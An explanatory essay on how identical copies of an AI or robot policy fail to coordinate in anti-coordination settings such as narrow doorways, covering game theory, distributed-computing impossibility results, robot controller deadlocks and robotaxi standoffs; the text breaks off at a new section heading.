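# Breaking symmetry when copies of the same AI policy meet each other

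## What goes wrong when an AI system meets its own copy

Symmetry breaking is the step by which agents that follow the same decision rule, in the same situation, come to act differently. It is often unnecessary, as when two drivers on a country road pass safely because both keep to the same side. On a single-lane bridge, however, acting alike causes trouble. If both drivers go, they meet in the middle, and if both wait, nobody crosses. Usually one driver waves the other across or loses patience first. Two machines with identical software may have no such difference between them, and companies now run single AI models as thousands or even millions of separate agents, which increasingly encounter each other.

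### Two robots at a door

Two delivery robots of the same make approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is only wide enough for one. Each robot runs a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes and remembers to what it does. The robots are copies, which are separate running instances of one policy, each with its own observations and memory. Their situation is also symmetric, meaning that it looks the same to every copy and swapping the robots would change nothing. Each is two metres from the door, moving at the same speed, with another robot straight ahead.

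*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how robots get through tight spaces, uses two robots at a narrow doorway as a standard example of symmetry. Both robots have the same information and incentives, and it would be equally good for either to go first. The difficulty is that nothing in the scene determines which one should.

If both robots advance, they collide, which the survey defines as the spaces occupied by the two bodies overlapping at some moment. If both hold back, they are in deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed. Any robot that gives way stands still for a moment, so a practical definition of deadlock needs a time limit. *GameChat* (2025), a paper on robots that negotiate in plain language, defines it as "a few seconds" in which no robot can move toward its goal. In livelock, agents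 keep acting and reacting but make no progress. For example, both robots roll forward, detect each other, reverse, find the door clear and roll forward again. Roboticists often call this oscillation, and a monitor that only checked whether the motors were turning would not detect it.

Perfect symmetry is rare in the physical world, and Chandra and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. They measure it with, roughly, the angle between the line joining two robots and the direction of their relative motion. When the angle is near zero, the robots are heading straight into conflict, and as it grows, conflict becomes less likely. Real speeds always differ by some tiny amount, so one robot is nearly always slightly ahead. But this helps only if the policy acts on the difference. A policy that ignores small differences will give both robots the same command.

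### The doorway game

In game theory, a game lists the players, the actions each can take, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under every combination of actions. In the doorway game, two agents choose Go or Wait at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. If both wait, each gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −4. If one goes and the other waits, both get through and their payoffs add up to 3. The game has two versions, which differ only in how much of that 3 each agent gets.

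| Robot A | Robot B | Equal shares (A, B) | Unequal shares (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Go | Go | −4, −4 | −4, −4 |
| Go | Wait | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1 |
| Wait | Go | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is realistic: a crash is worse than a stall, and a stall is worse than going second.

Equal shares suit two robots in one warehouse, where the owner cares only that both get through. The robots are then playing a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Unequal shares suit robots that work for different customers, each of whom would like their own parcel to arrive first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the same distinction. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have objectives that mirror each other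 but are not the same. The report uses "miscoordination" for failure among agents with the same objective and "conflict" for failure among agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap. With equal shares, any rule that sends exactly one robot through the door will satisfy everybody, but with unequal shares the rule also decides who gets the 2, and a robot's owner may have a reason to resist it.

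A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. One robot going while the other waits is an equilibrium in both versions. With unequal shares, for example, the robot that goes would drop from 2 to 0 if it waited, and the robot that waits would drop from 1 to −4 if it went. Deadlock is not an equilibrium, because either robot would do better by going while the other waited.

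Two robots can stay in a deadlock that either could profitably leave on its own, because they share a policy. Under the definition, one player changes its choice while the other's stays fixed, but a designer who edits a shared policy changes both robots' choices at once. If the policy outputs Wait in this situation, both robots wait. Changing the output to Go makes both robots go, which lowers each payoff from 0 to −4.

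Players can also choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as 10% to Go and 90% to Wait, and the player draws again at each encounter. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that play against themselves, notes that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. It also notes that a mixed equilibrium assumes independent draws. Independence is essential for copies because two robots with the same mixed strategy can act differently only if each makes its own draw.

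### Matching games and anti-coordination games

The doorway game is an anti-coordination game, in which players do well by choosing different actions. In a matching game, they do well by choosing the same action. Hammond and colleagues use a matching game, choosing which side of the road to drive on, to show that two good solutions can be incompatible. Driving is safe if everyone keeps left or if everyone keeps right.

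Exact copies easily solve matching games, because whichever side of the road the policy selects, it selects for both cars. Problems arise when the copies differ, as Hammond and colleagues showed in simulated scenes where cars had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right, and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. When paired, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards and forty scenes is a small test, but it isn't obvious that a more capable model would have done better, because each model was following a rule that works where everyone else follows it.

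In an anti-coordination game, being copies becomes a disadvantage. Two copies of a deterministic policy in a symmetric situation always do the same thing, so at the door they get either 0 each or −4 each. No deterministic policy lets them reach the outcomes worth 3 in total.

Language models show some of the same split. Sinishaw and colleagues had thirteen models play single rounds against their own copies without exchanging messages, and told each model only that its counterpart ran the same model. On their scale, 0 is a Nash benchmark, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Several small open-weight models scored above zero in the matching game and below −0.5 in the anti-coordination game. The researchers attribute this to identical reasoning, which leads both copies to the same option, as the matching game rewards. The two frontier models in the test, from Google and OpenAI, did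 far better at anti-coordination, so the failure is not inevitable.

Most real work contains both kinds of game. A team of programmers has to agree on a file format and avoid fixing the same bug twice. Making the agents more alike helps them agree on the format but also makes them more likely to duplicate the fix.

### Why copies now meet so often

Software is cheap to copy. Hammond and colleagues observe that a developer can spread the vast cost of training one advanced system over millions of instances, which gives developers a strong reason to run many copies of a few models.

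Vehicles are the most visible case. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). More cars mean more encounters between them, and some already go badly. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes three of the cars stuck on a dead-end street after two of them touched. Warehouses hold far larger fleets. *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (Francis, 2025) reports that Amazon reached that number in 2025 and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model meant to make the whole fleet's travel more efficient. The doorway problem arises when each robot decides for itself. Even a large fleet can avoid it by using a central traffic controller, which can send one robot ahead and hold another back even if the two are identical.

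Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 instances of Anthropic's model Claude working together on a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. But when the agents reached a single giant task, compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents was no more useful than running one. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports a slower form of this problem at the coding company Cursor, in a project that grew to hundreds of agents. When all the agents had equal status, they avoided the hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress. This is close to livelock, although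 Lin blames the lack of hierarchy and did not test whether a more varied set of models would have behaved differently.

Personal assistants may produce the most encounters between copies. Suppose a popular restaurant releases its last table at noon, and a hundred people have asked assistants that run on the same model to book it. All hundred requests may arrive in the same second, and the ninety-nine assistants that fail may then all try the same second-choice restaurant. Anthropic's researchers expect interactions between agents to grow fast, and their *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says these could plausibly come to outnumber those among people and those between people and agents.

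### Exact copies and correlated policies

The hundred assistants are not exact copies. A language model's policy includes the trained model, the instructions in its prompt and the software around it, and two agents are exact copies only if all of these are the same. If some of them differ, the agents' policies may still be correlated, meaning that they tend to make the same choice in the same situation but are not certain to.

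Agents running the same model can behave very similarly even when they are free to differ. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents on the same model chose the same name for a code branch. The company's researchers expect more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and often different models, but they still expect agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

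Buying models from several developers still leaves much of the correlation in place. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, over 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

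The more correlated two agents' choices are, the less often they get through the door. Suppose each agent goes half the time, and their choices have correlation r. The chance that they choose differently is (1 − r)/2, so independent agents get through half the time and agents that always make the same choice never do. At r = 0.77 the chance is about 11%. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.77 comes from forecasting errors rather than choices at a door, and the true figure for any pair of agents could be much higher or lower.

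Not every difference between copies helps. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues studied agents that learn while they play anti-coordination games, and derived a threshold of diversity below which the agents remain trapped in symmetric behaviour. Two assistants whose prompts differ only in the user's name could easily fall below such a threshold.

### Four remedies

Engineers and game theorists have four main ways to break the symmetry between copies. With randomization, each copy makes its own random draw, so the same policy can produce different actions. A convention is a shared rule that uses some feature of the situation to decide the outcome, such as "the robot leaving the room goes first." Role assignment gives each copy a distinct identity, rank or task before or during the encounter. With precommitment, one agent visibly binds itself to an action before the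 other chooses.

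## Why identical deterministic policies stay identical

Each of the four remedies either creates a difference between the copies or uses one that already exists. Copies of a deterministic policy need such a difference to act differently, because the policy always takes the same action given the same observation and memory. If two copies start in the same state and receive the same information at the same times, they stay identical for as long as they run.

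### Identical processors on a ring

The standard setting for the proof is a ring of identical processors, each connected only to its two neighbours. Their task is leader election, in which one processor must become the leader and the rest non-leaders. This is close to the doorway problem, because two robots that could elect a leader could let the leader go first.

Suppose four processors are arranged in a ring and work in rounds. In each round, every processor sends a message to its clockwise neighbour, receives one from its anticlockwise neighbour and updates its memory. All four run the same deterministic program and start with the same memory contents, s₀. In the first round, the program computes a message m₀ from s₀. Since all four processors hold s₀, they all send m₀ and all receive m₀. Each then computes its new memory from s₀ and m₀, so they all get the same result, s₁.

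The second round therefore begins as the first did, with all four processors in the same state, and it must end the same way. In every round t, each processor applies the program's update rule F to the same state sₜ and the same messages mₜ, so each computes the same next state, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, mₜ). By induction, the processors remain identical in every round. If one processor declares itself leader in round 1,000, the other three do so in the same round, and the ring has four leaders.

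Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, proves this for networks of any shape. He sorts the processors into classes whose members run the same code and have matching neighbours. If the members of each class start in the same state, some lockstep execution keeps them in the same state forever, so either all members of a class become leaders or none do. Knowing how many processors there are doesn't help, because they all know the same number. The textbook chapter *Leader Election* gives the same induction for a ring of known size.

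By this argument, no deterministic program can break the symmetry between the two robots at the door as long as they act in step. If each robot waits five seconds and then goes, both go at the same time. If each asks the other what it intends, both give the same answer. If each does the opposite of what the other did last time, both wait, then both go, then both wait again.

### What Angluin proved

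The computer scientist Dana Angluin published the founding result in 1980. Her theorem is narrower than the general impossibility result that later papers often attribute to her. For example, *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) says she proved deterministic symmetry breaking impossible among anonymous processors.

Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, give the exact condition, which concerns networks that fold onto a smaller network so that every processor has the same connections around it as the point it lands on. Mathematicians call the larger network a covering of the smaller one. No deterministic program can elect a leader on such a network, because processors that land on the same point can stay in the same state. For example, a ring of four folds onto a ring of two, with opposite processors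 landing on the same point. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, present Angluin's argument for this ring: when one processor decides that it is the leader, the opposite one does too.

The theorem covers every ring of composite length, such as four, six or nine. For rings of prime length, such as five, it was unclear whether election was possible until James Burns and Jan Pachl showed that it is if only one processor acts at a time.

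Angluin's processors also had an advantage that the robots at the door may lack, because her model lets any two neighbours settle between themselves which of them wins (*Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem*, 2007). Two processors on their own can therefore elect a leader, so her theorem doesn't apply to a single pair of robots. Her processors also succeed when every one is connected to every other (Kranakis, *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, 1996). The theorem is surprising because a ring of four still fails, even though each neighbouring pair can break its own tie. The relevant result for the two robots is the simpler induction about copies that act in step.

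### Five philosophers and five forks

The best-known problem of this kind is the dining philosophers problem. Edsger Dijkstra set it as a student exam exercise in 1965, using computers that competed for tape drives, and Tony Hoare later gave it its name. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher thinks for a while, gets hungry, and needs both adjacent forks to eat. Nobody can take a fork that a neighbour is holding.

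Suppose all five philosophers follow the same policy: take the left fork, take the right fork, eat, put both back. If they all get hungry at once, each takes the left fork and then waits for the right one, which the neighbour on that side will not release before eating. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes the result as a system that "locks up forever". If each philosopher instead puts the left fork down when the right one is taken, pauses and retries, the deadlock becomes a livelock, because five identical philosophers put their forks down together, pause for the same time and pick them up together.

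No better policy exists under the same conditions, as Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved. They ruled out any solution that combines four properties:

- It is deterministic.
- It is free of deadlock, so that whenever somebody is hungry, somebody eventually eats.
- It is fully distributed, with no central memory or controller, and each fork is accessible only to the two philosophers beside it.
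- It is symmetric, so that the philosophers are identical and start in the same state, and so do the forks.

In Lehmann and Rabin's proof, the philosophers move one at a time rather than simultaneously. Philosopher 1 takes one small step, such as picking up a fork, then philosopher 2 takes one, and so on around the table in repeated rounds. They claim that if the philosophers' states match at the start of a round, they match at the end. All five are about to take the same step, so if they reach for forks, they reach on the same side, and therefore for five different forks. No philosopher's step affects what another finds during that round.

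If one philosopher already holds a fork and reaches for the second, then by symmetry each of the others also holds one, on the same side. With five philosophers and five forks, none is left on the table, so the attempt fails and nobody ever eats.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, so a deterministic table could still run smoothly for years before this order of events, or one like it, came up. *Symmetric and Economical Solutions to the Mutual Exclusion Problem* also finds that no symmetric solution can be deterministic when processes compete for a single resource, as the two robots compete for the door.

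Every solution gives up one of the four properties or changes the setup. Dr. Dobb's mentions adding forks, seating fewer philosophers and hiring a waiter. Numbering the forks and always taking the lower number first also works, and Lehmann and Rabin had each philosopher choose at random which side to try first. A benchmark called DPBench has since used the problem to test language models.

### When acting alike is good enough

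Many tasks don't have this problem. A task avoids it if at least one good joint action, which specifies what every agent does, stays the same when the copies trade places. Swapping the two drivers leaves "both keep left" unchanged, so a single deterministic policy can produce it. At the door, swapping the robots turns "A goes and B waits" into "A waits and B goes", so the only joint actions that stay the same are the bad ones, where both wait and deadlock or both go and crash.

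Patil and colleagues use the XOR game, the simplest game that fails the test. Two players each choose between two actions and receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. In a larger version, any number of players must all choose different actions. The hundred assistants looking for a restaurant table face a similar problem, since any good outcome requires them to go to different places.

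The test has to describe actions in the terms the policy uses, such as "keep right" rather than "move east". When two robots meet in a wide corridor, each can keep to its own right. On a map, one moves east and the other west, but both follow the same instruction, and swapping them changes nothing. Widening a door enough for both robots to pass can therefore remove the need for symmetry breaking.

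Suppose the processors in a ring each hold a 0 or a 1, know the size of the ring, and agree on which way is clockwise. Kranakis reports that they can compute exactly those functions whose value stays the same when the inputs rotate around the ring. Each processor passes its own number to the left and then passes on whatever arrives from the right. In a ring of N processors, every processor has seen every number after N − 1 steps. Warehouse robots could use this method to count how many of them have low batteries. If they all did, however, they could not use it to choose which one should charge first.

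Only differences that the copies can detect can break the symmetry between them, so a floor plan can be misleading. Boldi and colleagues describe a network in which one processor occupies a position unlike any other, yet no distributed program can elect a leader. This disproves the conjecture that election fails only when every processor has an interchangeable twin on the map. To check whether two robots are in a symmetric situation, an engineer should compare the information they get from sensors and messages, as well as their positions.

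### Where a difference can come from

If every good outcome is asymmetric, the copies need some difference that the shared program doesn't contain. It can enter in six main ways.

| Source of difference | Example at the door | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The lower serial number goes first | The policy never receives the number |
| Position | The robot on the loading-bay side goes first | Neither side has a distinguishing feature |
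| Arrival order | The first robot to reach a line goes first | Both arrive between two sensor readings |
| Clock | The robot that started up earlier goes first | One power cut restarted both |
| Private randomness | Each robot draws a number and the higher one goes | Both generators start from the same seed |
| History | The robot that waited last time goes first | The robots have never met, or a reset cleared their memory |

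Giving each copy a unique number is the most direct solution, since the copies can agree in advance that the smallest number wins. The numbers also take up very little memory. Boldi and colleagues still see reasons to study systems without them, because it is unclear how copies could assign themselves unique numbers without a central authority, and numbers can get lost or corrupted.

Copies can use their positions to break symmetry only if they describe those positions in the same terms. Aspnes gives the example of processors in a line. If all of them agree on which way is left, each can identify itself by its distance from the left end. If they don't, the line looks the same when reversed, and each processor has a mirror image. Two robots facing each other across a plain doorway are in the second situation, because they form a line of two with no agreed left.

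Unlike the other sources of asymmetry, private randomness can create a difference where none existed. But Aspnes points out that independent coin flips may happen to agree for any given length of time, so no randomized program can guarantee a single leader by a certain round.

Different wake-up times alone can break the symmetry between identical deterministic programs, but only in some cases. In *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks*, Miller and Pelc (2020) studied identical radio nodes that run the same deterministic program and differ only in when they wake up. The nodes can elect a leader under some combinations of network and wake-up times but not others. A central algorithm can distinguish these cases, but Miller and Pelc proved that no distributed algorithm run by the nodes can.

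### Why uneven timing guarantees nothing

Timing often breaks the symmetry between identical policies, because real machines never run in perfect step. Boldi and colleagues note that if processors run at random speeds, the probability that two events happen at the same moment is zero. When only one of two processors acts at a time, the one that acts first can become the leader.

This works only if the second processor learns what the first has done before acting. Suppose each robot's controller reads its sensors ten times a second, and one robot reaches the door 30 milliseconds before the other. Both may take a reading before either has entered, find the doorway clear, and commit to Go. In that case, neither policy has any information about which robot arrived first.

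Larger groups can stay stuck even when differences in timing break every tie between neighbours. In Lehmann and Rabin's proof, no two of the five philosophers ever act at the same time, and each fork goes to whichever neighbour reaches it first, but the philosophers still deadlock.

Blanchard and Guerraoui, in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity*, worked out how much irregularity identical copies need to give themselves different numbers. They compare the copies' causal pasts. A copy's causal past is everything that could have influenced it so far: its own earlier steps, the information it received from others, and whatever influenced that information. If the copies know how many they are, they can all give themselves different numbers as long as the timing of events eventually gives each one a different causal past. If it doesn't, no program can guarantee that they will.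 For example, if opposite copies on a ring with an even number of copies are always activated together, they stay alike forever.

A designer can't rely on copies acting at different times, because shared causes, such as a power cut or a restaurant releasing a table at noon, tend to synchronize them.

### Why more intelligence does not help

The induction holds however powerful the processors are. Itai and Rodeh allow each processor infinitely many possible states and any computation in a single step, and a deterministic program still can't elect a leader. A more capable policy is a different function from inputs to actions, but copies of it still give equal outputs when they receive equal inputs.

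A robot might predict that the other will yield, and decide to go. Its copy makes the same prediction and also goes. If the robot foresees this and decides to yield, so does its copy, and another round of reasoning changes both decisions again. Training doesn't make the copies act differently either. Patil and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Fu and colleagues that a shared deterministic policy earns no reward in the XOR game, however long it is trained.

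A more intelligent policy can help when the inputs are only nearly equal, because it may notice a two-centimetre head start, or a serial number painted on the other robot, and have a sensible rule for using it. It may also choose the less harmful of two symmetric failures, such as waiting instead of crashing. The frontier models that did well at anti-coordination in Sinishaw and colleagues' test cannot have been deterministic copies with exactly equal inputs. The difference between them most likely came from the random draw that language models normally use to pick each word.

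## Deadlock and oscillation between robots and vehicles that run the same controller

Real robots have more options than Go and Wait. A robot's controller, the part of its policy that turns sensor readings into motor commands, sets a speed and a direction many times a second. A tiny difference in speed between two robots at a door could therefore grow until one is clearly ahead. With one widely studied kind of controller, the difference instead disappears as the robots get close.

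### How the pull and the push cancel

Many controllers combine a pull toward the goal with a safety rule that keeps the robot away from others. In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) worked out when the two cancel in controllers that use control barrier functions. These functions let a robot follow its preferred motion unless that would break a safety limit.

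In their model, each robot's preferred velocity points straight at its goal. The safety limit uses the quantity h = D² − Dₛ², where D is the distance between the robots and Dₛ is the smallest distance allowed. Under this limit, h may shrink no faster than γh, where γ is a constant the designer picks, so the robots have to approach more slowly as they get closer. Each robot is responsible for half of the limit. At every moment, it chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one among those that satisfy its half.

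Suppose two robots face each other, and each robot's goal lies on the line between them, somewhere behind the other robot. While they are far apart, the limit has no effect and both drive toward their goals. As they get closer, the limit begins to bind, perhaps for one robot first, and then for both. From that point h shrinks at exactly the permitted rate:

h(t) = h₀e^(−γt)

The gap therefore approaches Dₛ but never falls below it, so the robots stay safe but never reach their destinations. If Dₛ is 1 metre, γ is 1 per second and both limits bind from a gap of 2 metres, each robot is moving at 37.5 centimetres per second at that point. Five seconds later, the gap is 1.01 metres and each robot is moving at half a centimetre per second.

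Grover and colleagues proved that the two robots deadlock however strongly each controller steers toward its goal, even if one is tuned to drive much harder than the other. The tuning affects only the early phases. Once both limits bind, it drops out of the equations and the robots move at equal speeds. Giving each robot slightly different settings to break the symmetry would therefore not prevent deadlock in this case.

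A deadlocked robot is like a body at rest under opposing forces. Its pull toward its goal exactly balances the combined push from its neighbours, and only neighbours at exactly the distance Dₛ push. With two robots, the single push acts along the line between them, so it can cancel the pull only if the goal lies directly behind the other robot. Any sideways motion would upset the balance, but neither the pull nor the push has a sideways component, because the scene is the same on both sides of the line and the controller treats left and right alike.

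The same thing happens to three robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal on the far side. The triangle shrinks as they move inward, and they stop around its centre. In the laboratory, three Khepera robots (small wheeled research machines) also stalled under these controllers until somebody intervened by hand. The number of possible stuck arrangements grows combinatorially with the number of robots. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) had already found, in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, that robots that control their acceleration, within limits, rather than their velocity can reach the same kind of balance.

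Robots rarely meet in such exact alignment on an open floor. A doorway makes this alignment much more likely because both robots have to aim for the same gap, and the walls block the sideways motion that would free them.

### The reciprocal dance

Controllers that do step sideways can fail in another way. The velocity obstacle, which Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller proposed in 1998, is the set of velocities that would make a robot collide with another robot if the other kept its present velocity. The robot chooses a velocity outside this set. This works well against something that keeps moving as before, such as a trolley rolling across the floor, but a copy of the robot changes its velocity too because it is running the same calculation.

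Suppose two robots approach head on and need to move apart sideways at 0.4 metres per second to avoid a collision. Each robot plans as if the other will continue straight, so each moves to its own right at the full 0.4. They now separate at 0.8, twice the speed they need. In the next cycle, each robot calculates that the other's sidestep is enough by itself, so both turn back and are on a collision course again. Roboticists call this livelock the reciprocal dance, after the way people repeatedly sidestep into each other's path in corridors.

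Jur van den Berg and colleagues removed this oscillation in 2008 with reciprocal velocity obstacles, which build the other robot's reaction into the calculation. Each robot makes half of the necessary change. In the example, each moves sideways at 0.2 metres per second, so they separate at 0.4. If either went back to its straight course, they would separate at only 0.2, so the straight course stays ruled out and the robots pass. A later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), draws one boundary for each neighbour through the range of possible velocities. The robot then picks the velocity closest to its preferred one on the safe side of every boundary.

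ORCA comes with a proof that robots will not collide if every robot does its half of the avoiding. Copies of the same controller meet that condition automatically, which is an advantage for safety. The proof doesn't guarantee progress, because robots that stand still also avoid collisions. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes ORCA as prone to deadlock in narrow passages. Grover and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Douthwaite and colleagues that found deadlocks in symmetric situations across several variants of velocity obstacles. In a doorway, the walls keep robots from sidestepping, so they can only change speed. If each robot does half of the slowing down, both may stop.

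### Getting past each other in open space

Two robots stuck on an open floor can get past each other by circling, because moving at right angles to the line between them doesn't bring them closer. They have to circle in the same direction, which they do if the designer gives their shared policy a preference for one side.

A cruder fix is to add a small disturbance to each robot's motion. In the two-robot case, even a slight push off the line gives the pull toward the goal a sideways component. Several research groups have used this method, but Grover and colleagues rejected it because nothing guarantees that the robots won't fall back into deadlock. They instead designed a controller, run separately by each robot, that uses the known geometry of the deadlock to escape it. They proved that it gets the robots safely to their goals, and tested it on two and three robots in simulation and on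 real Khepera robots.

### Deciding who goes first at a doorway

Two robots cannot circle each other in a doorway that fits only one, so one has to go first. Chandra and colleagues observe that people manage this with very little effort. One person changes pace just enough for the other to get through, and neither has to stop.

*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) turns that habit into a rule. It and its successor, *LIVEPOINT* (2025), test for symmetry and, when it is present, make the smallest change of speed that will avoid the deadlock. In the calculation behind the rule, two robots of length l are each a distance d from the door and moving at almost the same speed. The first must travel d + l to clear the door completely before the second has travelled d, so it must be about 1 + l/d times as fast. For robots half a metre long, that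 is 1.25 times as fast at two metres from the door and twice as fast at half a metre, so adjusting early requires a much smaller change of speed. *LIVEPOINT* runs the test at every time step, before the robots move, and requires a speed ratio of at least two.

The calculation assumes that one robot is already slightly faster, and the rule increases the difference in speed. This works only if both robots agree on which is faster. If the difference is smaller than their sensor error, both might speed up or both might slow down.

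Other designers wait for a deadlock and then change the method of control. Wang and colleagues did this with a learned policy, which they trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and ran on every robot. Each robot monitors itself and its neighbours for three warning signs:

- The robot is moving slowly, and so is a neighbour that is making no progress toward its goal.
- The robot has not reached its next waypoint within a set time.
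- The robot and a neighbour are each other's most urgent collision risk.

Any of these triggers a planner, which selects the robots near the bottleneck, lays a small grid over the area and computes their paths jointly. Each robot gets its own list of closely spaced waypoints and follows it using the same learned policy as before. The copies now act differently because they receive different inputs. The system also keeps the group fixed for a while to stop robots from switching back and forth between the two modes.

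Wang and colleagues tested the policy with and without the planner in two simulated bottlenecks, a doorway 1.5 metres wide and a single-lane corridor 5 metres long. Robots started on both sides in mirror-image positions and had to swap places. A run counted as a success only if every robot reached its goal within 1,000 steps without any collisions.

| Number of robots | Doorway, policy alone | Doorway, with planner | Corridor, policy alone | Corridor, with planner |
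|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.63% | 100% | 8.82% | 100% |
| 6 | 47.95% | 98.44% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 39.34% | 95.45% | 0% | 100% |

The paper reports 100 runs for each setting, but 100 runs can't produce percentages such as 15.63, so the number of runs behind some of these figures is unclear. The differences are still far too large to be chance. In the doorway, the policy alone did worse with four robots than with eight, so those results are a poor guide to how the problem grows with the number of robots. The corridor results are clearer, since the policy alone never succeeded with six or more robots.

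The proof that the planner will clear a deadlock requires that each connected part of the grid have at least two empty cells and that the local problem have a solution. The robots must also be able to exchange information. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the method saves time overall, since robots may have to wait or take detours.

Robots can also settle the order among themselves as they approach. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) reports simulations in which robots that took other robots' choices into account got through a corridor almost every time, even when each considered only some of the others. When every robot treated the rest as static obstacles, the success rate fell to 0%.

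The most recent approach tries to prevent deadlock by design. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) added a "yielding matrix" to a barrier-function controller. This table of numbers encodes how the robots influence each other, and it lets a designer express preferences about who yields without fixing a strict priority order. They derived conditions on the matrix and on the robots' preferred motion that exclude deadlock, and in simulation the method also handled robots that broke down. Like the uneven tuning that failed in Grover and colleagues' model, the matrix can make robots behave differently from one another, but it changes how they respond to each other rather than how hard each one heads for its goal.

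### Robotaxis that block each other

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run copies of the same driving policy, and bystanders have filmed many of their failures on public streets. It is hard to tell from these videos whether a failure was a symmetric deadlock, because they show where the cars stopped but not what the software was computing.

Jakob Foerster, who studies coordination between AI agents at the University of Oxford, posted one of these videos in July 2024 with the description "Two Waymo cars fail to coordinate with each other". *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), which Foerster co-authored, cites it as a case of failed tie-breaking in a deployed system. This is a reasonable reading by an expert, but not an investigation of the cars' software.

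A later case looks much like the doorway game. In August 2026, ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* showed two cars blocking each other from turning in Miami Beach. According to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*, the 21-second video shows both cars motionless while traffic builds up behind one of them, until one car turns right. The date and cause of the standoff are unknown. A timer, a small change in the traffic or a remote operator could have broken the tie.

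*Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, an undated DM News post on a taxi firm's blog, describes what may be livelock. Two cars met in a street with room for only one and repeatedly edged forward and hesitated. The blog is a weak source, and its account rests on a TikTok clip.

The best-known standoff is weaker evidence of symmetry than the word "standoff" suggests. On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo said that two empty cars "made minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn, in a statement quoted in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025). KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the third car, coming from the other direction, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. Futurism's *Bumper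 to Bumper* reports that a worker got into one car and backed it up by hand, and that the other then began to drive away but stopped again.

The public facts do not show that symmetry caused this incident. The video begins after the contact, so it doesn't show whether the two cars had made matching choices beforehand. Cars that have just touched may well stop regardless of their software, and the third car had an obstacle in front of it. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that self-driving cars rely on rigid rules, while people use eye contact and body language, and that this can make the cars hesitate when several of them meet. His general explanation is plausible, but he did not have the cars' records.

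Federal crash data don't show how often self-driving cars crash into each other. Zhou reports that the data included more than 1,400 Waymo crashes between July 2021 and November 2025 but did not separate crashes with human drivers from crashes with other self-driving cars.

### When a whole fleet reacts in the same way

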